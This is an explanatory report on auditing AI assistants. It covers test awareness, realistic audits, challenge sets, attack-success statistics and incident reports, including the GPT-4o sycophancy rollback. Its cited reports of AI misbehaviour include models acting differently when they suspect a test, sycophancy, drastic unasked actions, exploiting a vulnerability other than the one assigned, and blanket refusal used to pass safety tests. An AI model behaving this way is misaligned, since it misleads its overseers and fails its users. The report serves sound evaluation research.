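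Comparing runs where an assistant suspects a test with runs where it doesn't gives a first idea of how suspicion affects its behavior. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. This doesn't show that suspicion made it safer, because a blatant hazard could both raise suspicion and make the right action obvious.

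Researchers can better isolate the cause of a difference in behaviour by changing only what the prompt says about the situation. Nayan and colleagues put 200 harmful requests to 35 models, which complied with 18.0% of them on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said instead that the situation was real. The similar drops are hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply behave better when they think they are being tested. Some models complied more when the prompt called the situation hypothetical, one of them by 30 percentage points. However, the models were fairly small, and an explicit label is a cruder signal than the clues a model might notice by itself.

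The most direct experiments alter a model's awareness that it is being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that removing this awareness reliably increased misbehaviour in work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to tests and monitoring in Claude Mythos Preview, the model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but deception and power-seeking changed little, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the experiment. In one example, the same signal described both a test and a manipulative user, so suppressing it could make a model more compliant for reasons unrelated to tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 stated awareness of being tested much more often than earlier models did, with "only modest behavioral effects" so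 far.

The direction of the error can also depend on what the model has concluded. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates the belief that a setting is simulated from the recognition that somebody is testing the model's alignment. The test overstates the danger if the model does things it would otherwise avoid because it thinks nothing is real, and understates it if the model holds back because it recognises an alignment test. The belief that a setting is simulated can also be wrong, as in incidents in 2026 where Claude models acted harmfully while stating that the setting was simulated.

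On this evidence, awareness of being tested can change a model's behaviour, most clearly by making the model less willing to go along with harmful requests. No single correction to the results works for every test. Nearly all of the experiments concern harmful or deceptive acts, and awareness probably matters less for ordinary mistakes. If the airline's assistant has retrieved an outdated refund policy, for example, it won't learn the right deadline by noticing the test.

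### More realistic automated audits

A model may suspect a test because of the task or because of the environment, such as implausible tool results. To separate these causes, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, took ordinary coding tasks from their own staff's sessions with Claude Code and used Petri to re-create them with realistic instructions and tools. Given pairs of real and simulated sessions, the best model they tested could pick out the simulated one only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the same set-up offered chances to sabotage safety research, models recognised the tests much more easily. A test can still represent real behaviour if its task would arouse the same suspicion in real use, but this reasoning does not cover suspicion caused by an artificial environment, which real users would not encounter.

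In September 2026, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tried two further improvements to Petri in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. One uses extra computation on every message or tool result that the auditor model writes. The auditor drafts four versions, and a copy of the target criticises anything in them that looks like a test. The auditor then revises each draft, and the copy keeps either the old or the new version, whichever looks more like real use. After two rounds, the four remaining versions compete in pairs and the winner enters the conversation. The other improvement runs the target inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, so that the target's instructions and tool definitions are genuine.

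To measure realism, the researchers showed a copy of the target model an audit transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the model chose the audit transcript. A score of 50% would mean the model could not tell them apart.

| Target | All scenarios: ordinary Petri | With extra computation | Coding scenarios: ordinary Petri | In real coding software |
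|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Combining the methods gave the best result on the coding scenarios for every target, though GPT-5.5 still reached only 9%. The gains from real software alone were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The audits were still recognisable when their tasks were ordinary. When the researchers started audits with the first messages of 50 real coding sessions, neither method alone reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

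Stated awareness improved much more than detectability. In an earlier version of the experiment with Claude Opus 4.7, the average score for stated awareness fell from 19% of the scale to under 1%. The model still picked out the audit in 89% of comparisons, so an auditor who searched only its reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

The extra computation would be enough to lengthen an audit from 30 turns to about 235. Using it for more turns instead uncovered more worrying behaviour, but in less realistic conversations, so the better choice depends on whether the auditor wants to find failures or to trust good results. Refinement also made some audits drift from their intended subject, especially with GPT-5.5. It also lets a copy of the target influence the audit, which could become a weakness if a model tried to steer the test.

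More realistic audits raised scores for concerning behaviour in Sonnet 4.6 and lowered them in GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 complied when harmful steps were buried in routine work, after refusing blunter versions. GPT-5.5's failures had often been drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator unasked, in contrived situations that the realistic audits no longer created. Slater and colleagues also saw less cheating in some audits that drew on a real codebase.

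Real records can make the simulated parts of a conversation more convincing. Williams and colleagues replayed coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, using a model to simulate the tools. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge model mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids. The researchers had tuned the simulator against that judge, and both versions shared the same real opening, so this was an easier standard than the one Ahlqvist's team set. The method also depends on records that outside auditors rarely have.

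### What an auditor can do

Auditors can report a measure of realism beside each result. For the invented airline, they might report that the assistant gave the right refund deadline in 76 of 80 conversations, and that a detector given pairs of one test conversation and one real customer chat identified the test in 90% of them. They should name the detector and describe the real chats, because if those chats cover other topics, such as homework, the detector could pick out a refund test by topic alone. If the assistant's reasoning is hidden, as in many products, they should say so instead of recording that the assistant never said it suspected a test.

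Real conversation openings contain the misspellings, missing facts and odd requests that auditors tend not to invent. The airline can take them from its own records, with personal details removed. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, though it reflects older models and habits. After the opening, a person or a simulated user still has to play the customer. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full set of tasks with simulated users, running a smaller set of both easy and hard tasks with people, and then checking whether the conclusions hold.

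Testing on the live product removes the clues that come from an artificial environment. The tester's messages can still reveal the test, though, so a volunteer who pastes in a perfectly punctuated dilemma gains little from using the real website.

Good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of how an assistant behaves in real use, particularly if the test concerns something the model could choose to do or not do. Suppose the airline's assistant refuses to confirm a refund that staff supposedly approved, and its reasoning mentions that this looks like a test. The auditor has learned that the assistant can refuse, but needs a version of the case that looks less like a test to find out whether it usually would. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, stating that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across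 settings.

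## How are challenge cases chosen, and what does a hard test measure?

Most conversations with a well-made assistant go well, so an auditor who tests ordinary ones will see few failures. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the assistant fails one case in ten on a challenge set, 29 cases give the same chance of seeing a failure, but the failure rate then depends on how hard the builder made the set.

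Challenge cases are older than chatbots. In 1990 Margaret King and Kirsten Falkedal described test suites for machine translation in which each sentence isolates one linguistic difficulty. Pierre Isabelle, Colin Cherry and George Foster revived the approach in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017), using 108 English sentences that are hard to translate into French and a yes-or-no question about each translation. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues turned it into a systematic procedure for testing other language software in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). Their CheckList method has testers list abilities, such as handling negation, and write many short cases for each. In the same year Yixin Nie and colleagues published *Adversarial NLI*. They paid people to write examples that a model got wrong, trained a stronger model partly on those examples, and then had people write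 examples that the stronger model got wrong.

### Four ways to choose a hard case

An expert can write two cases that differ only in one detail that should change the answer. For the invented airline, two passengers might send the same message about a father's death, except that one flight leaves tomorrow and the other left yesterday. The assistant should tell the first passenger to apply before departure and tell the second it is too late. An assistant that refuses everybody gets one of the two right, so the auditor counts a pass only when both answers are correct. *XSTest* (Paul Röttger and colleagues, 2023) uses this design, testing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, alongside requests that a model should refuse.

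Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Successful attempts, and sometimes near misses, become test cases. What red-teamers find depends on their skill and their access. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations a special connection that showed them which safeguard had blocked an attempt. They looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it is trained to refuse, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches, many of which could also use the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' written policies, did find new jailbreaks. The two efforts may have applied different thresholds, but the difference in results is a reason to state what access testers had when reporting that they found no severe jailbreaks.

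A builder can also collect many questions and keep those that models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, excluded every question that a leading model could answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1, the best of the models, scored 8%. The scores were low partly because of this filter. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) used a looser rule that let contributors submit a question if at most three of five models solved it. Contributors also had to avoid questions that models fail for a trivial reason, such as mistaking a variable named π for the number.

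Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 20 of which have a wrong official answer, and the models can solve 90% of the sound ones. The builder discards 882 sound questions and keeps 98. All 20 faulty questions stay in, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 2% to 17%.

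This seems to have happened in practice. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. A physicist who answered all 99 correctly would therefore score about 84%. The questions were all text-only and needed several steps of reasoning, so the error rate may be different in the rest of the exam.

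The last method is to search real conversations for difficult ones. These contain combinations of circumstances that no expert would think to write, but only a company with access to its users' conversations can search them at scale. It may start from conversations that users flagged, or have its own graders look for poor responses. OpenAI has used conversations found this way as a regular safety test since 2025.

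### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's older "Standard" test checked whether a model would produce content that the company's policies forbid. By August 2025, OpenAI's recent models passed almost every case, so the test was saturated and its scores could no longer show progress. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety report, OpenAI announced plans to stop publishing the old test in favour of a harder set called Production Benchmarks. The conversations in the new set resemble real traffic, run over many turns and cover several languages. A language model grades the responses, and a response passes if it stays within policy, even if it is unhelpful or incorrect.

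OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and it warns in its reports that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The table shows pass rates from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, and GPT-5.5's scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July.

| Category | GPT-5.4 Thinking, April | GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5.5, July |
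|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 97.1% | 97.9% | 94.0% |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 100% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Harassment | 79.0% | 82.2% | merged with hate |
| Hate | 94.3% | 86.8% | 100% |
| Extremism | 100% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Self-harm | 98.7% | 95.9% | 91.7% |
| Violence (renamed "gore" in July) | 83.1% | 84.6% | 80.0% |
| Sexual content | 93.3% | 92.5% | 94.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.6% | 94.1% | 93.8% |

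Some of the differences in the table have little to do with safety. GPT-5.5's lower April score for hate came from the grader marking translations of hateful text as failures, although OpenAI's policies allow them. Hard sets are prone to this kind of error because they contain many cases near the edge of a policy, where graders make most of their mistakes.

The fall in the extremism score from 100% to 92.5% may come from only four conversations that GPT-5.5 failed, since all the extremism scores in OpenAI's 2026 reports are consistent with a set of 53 cases. If two equally safe models disagreed on only four cases, the same model would fail all four by chance one time in eight. OpenAI judged that most of the declines in the April table were not statistically significant.

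The July column shows why challenge scores are hard to compare over time. OpenAI merged harassment with hate, and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on the combined category, higher than it had scored on either part in April. A merged score should fall between its parts, so the cases, the grader or the model must have changed as well. GPT-5.4 Thinking's hate score stayed at 94.3% in the July report, although the category now included harassment, on which it had scored only 79.0%. OpenAI may have carried older scores over without rerunning the tests. It warns readers not to compare the July figures with those in earlier reports, and scores within a single row may not be comparable either.

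The set is more useful for comparing models that OpenAI tests together. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 70.8% of the gore cases and GPT-5.5 passed 80.0%. Gore was the only category in which OpenAI acknowledged that the new models did worse. For GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI reported results "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol's in all its safety evaluations. It tested the model without the filters and other safeguards of the finished product, so the scores measure only one component of the assistant.

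A model could also pass every case in such a set by refusing every request. OpenAI therefore measures how often its models refuse legitimate requests, and reports that Astra improved on both counts. It is less confident about GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, whose better resistance to jailbreaks may come partly from refusing more requests of every kind.

### How an unchanged model appears to improve

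Choosing cases that the assistant failed before creates a statistical problem, even if every case and every grade is sound. Suppose a company runs 10,000 prompts through its assistant once. The assistant has a 1% chance of failing each of 9,000 easy prompts and a 50% chance of failing each of 1,000 hard ones. The company puts every failed prompt into a challenge set and later reruns the same assistant on that set.

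| Prompts | Number | Chance of failure | Failures on the first run | Of those, failures on the second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 1% | 90 | about 1 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 250 |
| All | 10,000 | 5.9% on average | 590 | about 251 |

The assistant failed all 590 prompts in the set on the first run because the company chose only prompts it had failed. On the second run, the unchanged assistant fails about 43% of them. A manager comparing the two figures could believe that engineers had fixed more than half of the failures. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. Prompts entered the set partly because they were difficult and partly because the assistant had bad luck on one run, and that bad luck does not carry over to the next.

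The company can fix this by using one run to choose the cases and fresh runs to score them. The old assistant's baseline failure rate is then 43% instead of 100%. The company can also require several failures before it keeps a prompt. If it requires three in a row, about 125 hard prompts and almost no easy ones remain. The assistant fails half of these on the next run, which is its true failure rate for hard prompts. This stricter set gives a cleaner measurement but misses more problems, because it leaves out 875 of the 1,000 hard prompts.

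Even with a fresh baseline, a challenge set favours models other than the one whose failures were used to build it. Suppose a new assistant is exactly as good as the old one, failing 5.9% of the original 10,000 prompts, but has its own 1,000 hard prompts, unrelated to the old assistant's. It will fail about 5.9% of the 590 prompts in the challenge set, or 35. The old assistant fails 251 of them, so the new one looks seven times safer even though the two are equally safe. The actual distortion is usually smaller because real models share many weaknesses.

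### Jailbreaks collected from older models

OpenAI's published tests of GPT-6 Astra are an example of this problem. OpenAI had attacker models try to jailbreak earlier GPT models, collected the resulting prompts into a fixed set, and then ran old and new models on it. The table shows the share of prompts for which each model refused to give unsafe help.

| Subject of the prompts | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
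|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe risk | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

OpenAI points out that the older models' low scores are expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the release, says Astra gets to "move last". An attacker targeting Astra would look for prompts that work on it, and the fixed set contains none chosen for that reason.

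Some of the improvement is probably still real. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra could not simply have learned that model's patterns of attack. OpenAI also tried attackers that adapt to each answer over several turns, and Astra again did better than its predecessors. This comparison is fairer because the attacker can look for weaknesses in each model separately. The fixed set shows convincingly that Astra resists most of the attacks that used to work, but the adaptive test is needed to measure how much harder it has become to find new ones.

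### How many attempts?

The adaptive test also varies the attempt budget, the number of tries the attacker gets. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt, so even when failures are rare, the chance of at least one grows quickly with the budget. If a model fails 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing with a budget of 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With a budget of 300, that chance rises to 95%.

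OpenAI's tests of indirect prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains hostile instructions, show how much risk a good score can leave when an attacker tries repeatedly. GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of the attacks in an internal test, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. At these rates, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 98% chance against the older model. The improvement is large by either measure, but Astra sounds much less safe when described by its 19% risk over 100 attempts than by its 99.79% score.

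Real attempts are not fully independent, so an auditor should measure the success rate over many attempts, not calculate it from the rate for a single try. Suppose one assistant fails any prompt 1% of the time, while another always fails one prompt in 100 and never fails the rest, so both have a failure rate of 1%. If an attacker picks a prompt at random and sends it 100 times, the chance of at least one success is 63% with the first assistant and 1% with the second. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measured repeated attempts directly for OpenAI, using 1,810 attacks from its own collection. Over 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated a success rate of 8.5% against Astra with its safeguards on, and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

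Grading errors accumulate in the same way. If a grader wrongly marks one safe answer in 200 as harmful, a model that never fails will appear to fail at least once in 39% of 100-attempt tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the model's August update, says that in tests with many attempts, both the model and the grader have to be right every time, and that scores are expected to vary more.

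Which figure matters depends on who is making the attempts. A bereaved passenger asks the airline's assistant about a refund once or twice and acts on the answer, so the airline should care about the failure rate per conversation, multiplied by the number of passengers who ask. A fraudster who wants the assistant to approve a refund against the rules can try many times and needs to succeed only once, so the relevant measure is the worst case over many attempts. The same measure applies to any harm so serious that even one success is unacceptable. It also applies to agents that read thousands of emails and web pages, even if their users are honest, because each page is another chance for someone else's attack to work.

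### Humanity's First Exam

Repeated attempts can also reveal unreliability on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer easily. One is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

To create Humanity's First Exam, Google researchers started with widely shared social-media posts about silly mistakes by new models. They used these, along with other collections of failures and school-level questions, to list simple abilities, and wrote new "seed" questions for each. A seed qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to judge that the question was simple and relatable, and that it would be shocking for a leading model to fail it. The finished exam has 136 families of four questions, each with a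 seed and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

Five models with four tries each have 20 chances to fail. If every model gets a question wrong only 1% of the time, there is still an 18% chance of at least one error in those 20 tries, so the filter lets in some questions that models almost always answer correctly. The high scores on single attempts are therefore unsurprising. The best five of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on one try, and with four tries they solved at least one question in every family. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between what it could do at its best and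 what it did consistently.

Part of the fall comes from requiring four right answers in a row, which a model that is right 97% of the time would manage only 89% of the time. The five models used for filtering date from before June 2026, so the exam may make later models look better than they are. Despite this selection problem, the gap between a model's single-try and consistent scores is still informative, because both scores come from the same questions.

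The exam doesn't show how often people encounter such failures. The reviewers chose questions for their shock value, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Such errors matter little to an airline whose customers only type. Kelly and colleagues found that letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text, so a company whose assistant reads photographs of damaged luggage would have more reason to worry.

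### What a hard set is good for

The strongest argument for challenge sets is that they find failures efficiently and can tell strong models apart. On an easy test of 1,000 cases, two good models might fail two and five, a difference that could easily be luck. On a harder set of the same size, they might fail 200 and 300, which would be a clear difference. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) makes a similar argument for Humanity's Last Exam, noting that models already scored above 90% on popular tests, which limited what those tests could measure.

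The main objection is that readers mistake the failure rate for a forecast. GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the harassment cases in April, while OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of its responses in ordinary traffic would be flagged for harassment. A simple correction cannot convert one rate into the other. For a test of gender bias, OpenAI selected over 600 prompts that had produced a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes these prompts as ten times harder than normal traffic, and OpenAI divides the measured bias by ten to estimate bias in typical use. This works only if the ratio stays at ten for each new model. If a developer has trained a model to do well on prompts like these and it still shows bias elsewhere, the estimate will be too low.

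A hard set is safer for ranking models than for estimating failure rates, but even the ranking can be wrong if the set comes from one model's failures. A builder can reduce this risk by collecting failures from several models, including competitors', and reporting which model supplied each case. If the ranking changes when the builder leaves out one model's cases, the set depends too much on that model.

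### How challenge sets wear out

Challenge sets become outdated quickly because they show developers exactly what to work on. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% at its release in early 2025 to 48.4% by 12 February 2026. Much of such a rise may be real progress, but some may come from leakage, which occurs when test cases, or very similar material, end up in a model's training data. The model can then answer those cases from memory but fail a new case of the same kind.

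In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the cases in one of its prompt injection tests came from the same data it had used for training, so a good score did not show that a model could withstand new attacks. By August, GPT-5.6 Sol was resisting all the test's attacks that arrived through connected services such as email. In September, OpenAI dropped the test as saturated and relied on attacks from an automated red-teamer instead. OpenAI had already replaced an older jailbreak test that GPT-5's reasoning version passed at least 99.5% of the time.

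Leakage can be harder to spot when a test draws on public events. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that its training data had included some of them. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company then built a new version of the test using flaws from the previous three months. Astra still clearly outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that memory accounted for only part of its advantage.

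Builders can slow a test's ageing by keeping most of its cases private. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Kelly and colleagues released only about 20% of their questions, and that Google paired the launch with a three-week contest offering $50,000 to people who find new tasks that leading models fail. But outsiders can't check private questions for wrong answers. And when builders switch to a new set of cases, the scores no longer continue the old series. To connect the two series, an auditor has to run at least one older model on both the old and new sets, using fresh runs for each.

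A saturated set is still useful as a regression test. For Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that none had started working again.

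## What do complaints and incident reports show, and what do they leave out?

Auditors build scenario tests and challenge sets around the failures they expect. Complaints and incident reports describe things that actually went wrong, so they can reveal failures that no auditor thought of. But a failure appears in them only if somebody noticed it and took the trouble to report it. A file of complaints is therefore also a selective sample, and the people who selected it weren't trying to build a test.

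### Where the records are

| Source | What a record usually contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating or flag in the product | a click, sometimes a comment, often a link to the conversation | the company |
| Support ticket | the customer's account and the staff's reply | the company |
| Complaint to a regulator | the customer's account and the company's answer | the regulator, which may publish a summary |
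| Court filing | allegations, and the parts of a transcript that help one side | usually the public |
| Press report | the most striking part of an exchange, often a screenshot | the public |
| Public incident database | a title, a date, a summary and links to news stories | the public |
| Report required by law | a date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies | the authority |

Outsiders usually can't see the most detailed records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that a user who reports a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's ID, which lets staff find the stored logs. A thumbs-down without a comment is harder to interpret, because the answer may have been wrong, rude, slow or just unwelcome.

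Public records contain much less information. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, keeps a record of how the delivery firm DPD's chatbot swore at a customer after a software update. The record, *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism*, consists of a short machine-written summary, a set of labels such as "reputational" harm, and links. It mentions that the customer was testing the bot's limits but omits what he typed, which an auditor would need to try the same thing on another assistant.

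### From a failure to a report

A failure appears in a company's complaints only if the user notices it, blames the assistant, cares enough to complain and finds somewhere to do so. The company then has to file the complaint under the right heading. Suppose that in one year the invented airline's assistant gives 1,000 passengers the wrong refund deadline and insults 20. With the made-up numbers below, each kind of failure results in 15 complaints on file.

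| Stage | Wrong deadline | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant fails | 1,000 | 20 |
| The passenger notices | 300 | 20 |
| The passenger blames the assistant | 150 | 20 |
| The passenger cares enough to complain | 60 | 18 |
| The passenger finds a channel | 30 | 16 |
| The airline files it as an assistant failure | 15 | 15 |

A manager who reads only the complaints would think the two problems equally common, when one is 50 times as common as the other.

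Most plausible wrong answers never lead to a complaint because the user doesn't notice the error. A passenger wrongly told that she can claim a refund later will find out when the airline refuses her claim, but one wrongly told that no refund exists will probably never apply and never find out. In the customer-service experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants counted most of the failed conversations as successes, so they would have had no reason to complain about them.

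Errors are much more likely to be noticed when someone is paid to check for them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, of which 19 concerned false citations and similar errors in court papers, policy documents and journalism. Judges and opposing lawyers look up citations, but few people look up the ones in a school essay, so the same error by the same assistant is far less likely to be recorded if it appears in an essay.

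At the second step, a passenger may decide that she misread the answer, or blame the airline's staff for changing their minds. Minor errors go unreported at the third step because they aren't worth the effort of complaining. Flattery also goes unreported at this step, because a user who is pleased to hear that a reckless business plan is brilliant sees no reason to complain.

The people worst affected may be unable to report anything. In cases where an assistant allegedly encouraged a delusion or a suicide, the report often comes from relatives, police or lawyers, long after the conversation. Several such cases from 2025 entered the database only in mid-2026. Even when someone does complain, a complaint about a refused refund may go into a folder marked "refunds", where a search for chatbot failures won't find it.

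### What drug safety has learned about voluntary reports

Medicine has relied on voluntary reports for much longer. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors and now patients report suspected side effects, began in 1964 after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Such schemes are good at revealing unexpected harms, but researchers have also measured how much they miss.

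Researchers measure under-reporting by finding side effects another way, such as searching hospital records, and checking how many of them reached the reporting scheme. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006). The median under-reporting rate was 94%, or about one report for every 17 reactions. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

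In the middle half of the studies, the share of reactions that went unreported ranged from 82% to 98%, so 100 reports would represent about 560 reactions at the lower rate and 5,000 at the higher. That range is too wide to estimate the total reliably by multiplying the reports by 17.

Reporting rates also change over time. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, introduced a new tablet in New Zealand with the same active ingredient but different inactive ones. In *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (2009), Kate Faasse, Tim Cundy and Keith Petrie write that the country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the drug in 30 years. The centre then received more than 1,400 in 18 months, as newspapers and television covered patients' complaints about the new tablet. The yearly rate rose roughly 2,000-fold. Some patients may well have reacted badly to the change, but the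 drug can't have become 2,000 times as harmful.

A count of reports also doesn't show how many people took the drug. Twenty reports would be alarming for a drug with 1,000 users but might not be for one with ten million. Regulators can estimate the number of users from sales or prescriptions.

All three problems apply to assistants: most failures go unreported, publicity prompts reports, and the public seldom knows how much people used the product for the task in question. Under-reporting may well be worse for assistants than for drugs, because doctors are trained to ask whether a drug caused a new symptom, while someone asking a chatbot about a refund usually has no expert at hand. Nobody appears to have published a figure for assistants comparable to the 94%, and there is no good reason to assume that the 94% applies to them.

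The comparison with drugs fails in other ways. A tablet's formula usually stays the same for years, whereas an assistant may have changed several times between a failure and the complaint about it. But an assistant's maker may have stored the whole conversation, while no regulator can go back and watch a drug act in a patient's body. With stored conversations, the company can search for failures that nobody reported and measure use directly.

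Causes are in one respect easier to establish for an assistant than for a drug, because a log can show that the assistant gave the wrong deadline. But when the alleged harm is something the user did weeks later, such as a suicide attempt, the assistant's part in it is at least as hard to determine as a drug's would be.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented assistant failure that company tests missed and users caught came from an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI reported in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

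Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. The company then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how two groups respond to two versions. Those users seemed to like it, based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

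The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some thought the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about a change in tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, although staff had discussed it as a risk for some time. OpenAI was researching related problems, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

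The update's rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon posted examples of sycophantic replies. The BBC's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* (2025) describes ChatGPT praising one user for stopping their medication and another for choosing, in a made-up dilemma, to save a toaster at the expense of several animals. OpenAI's own description of the behaviour includes validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

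By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Users' ratings probably helped cause the failure. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that this one and others together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment.

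User ratings therefore biased both the training and the A/B test. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so training on their clicks taught the model to agree, and the A/B test then used similar clicks to evaluate the result. A company that assumes it is serving users well because they rarely click thumbs-down will miss problems with answers that users like.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks and let behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a release even when the metrics are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, test some releases with volunteers first, and explain even small updates publicly. In the first statement, it promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction more heavily when using their feedback.

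Complaints worked within about three days here, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The change was sudden, so people could compare the assistant with the one they had used the week before, and it affected a vast audience that readily shared screenshots. If the same shift had come in ten small steps, fewer users might have noticed. The episode also gives no failure rate, because OpenAI did not say in either statement how many users complained or what share of conversations the problem affected.

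### What an investigator needs

A complaint is usually enough to show that something went wrong, but finding the cause takes more information. Ezell and colleagues list the records an investigator needs for AI agents, which are assistants that act through tools such as browsers and payment systems. They group possible causes into faults in the system's design or training, problems in the situation (such as a misleading web page), and errors in how the agent handled the task. The table applies their list to the case of a passenger who got the wrong refund deadline.

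| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The passenger's messages and the assistant's replies | whether she mentioned the death and exactly what the assistant promised |
| The system prompt | whether the airline's own instructions contained the error |
| Retrieved documents and tool records | whether the assistant fetched an outdated policy page or the booking search failed |
| The model's written reasoning | whether it misread a correct page, though written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reached its answer |
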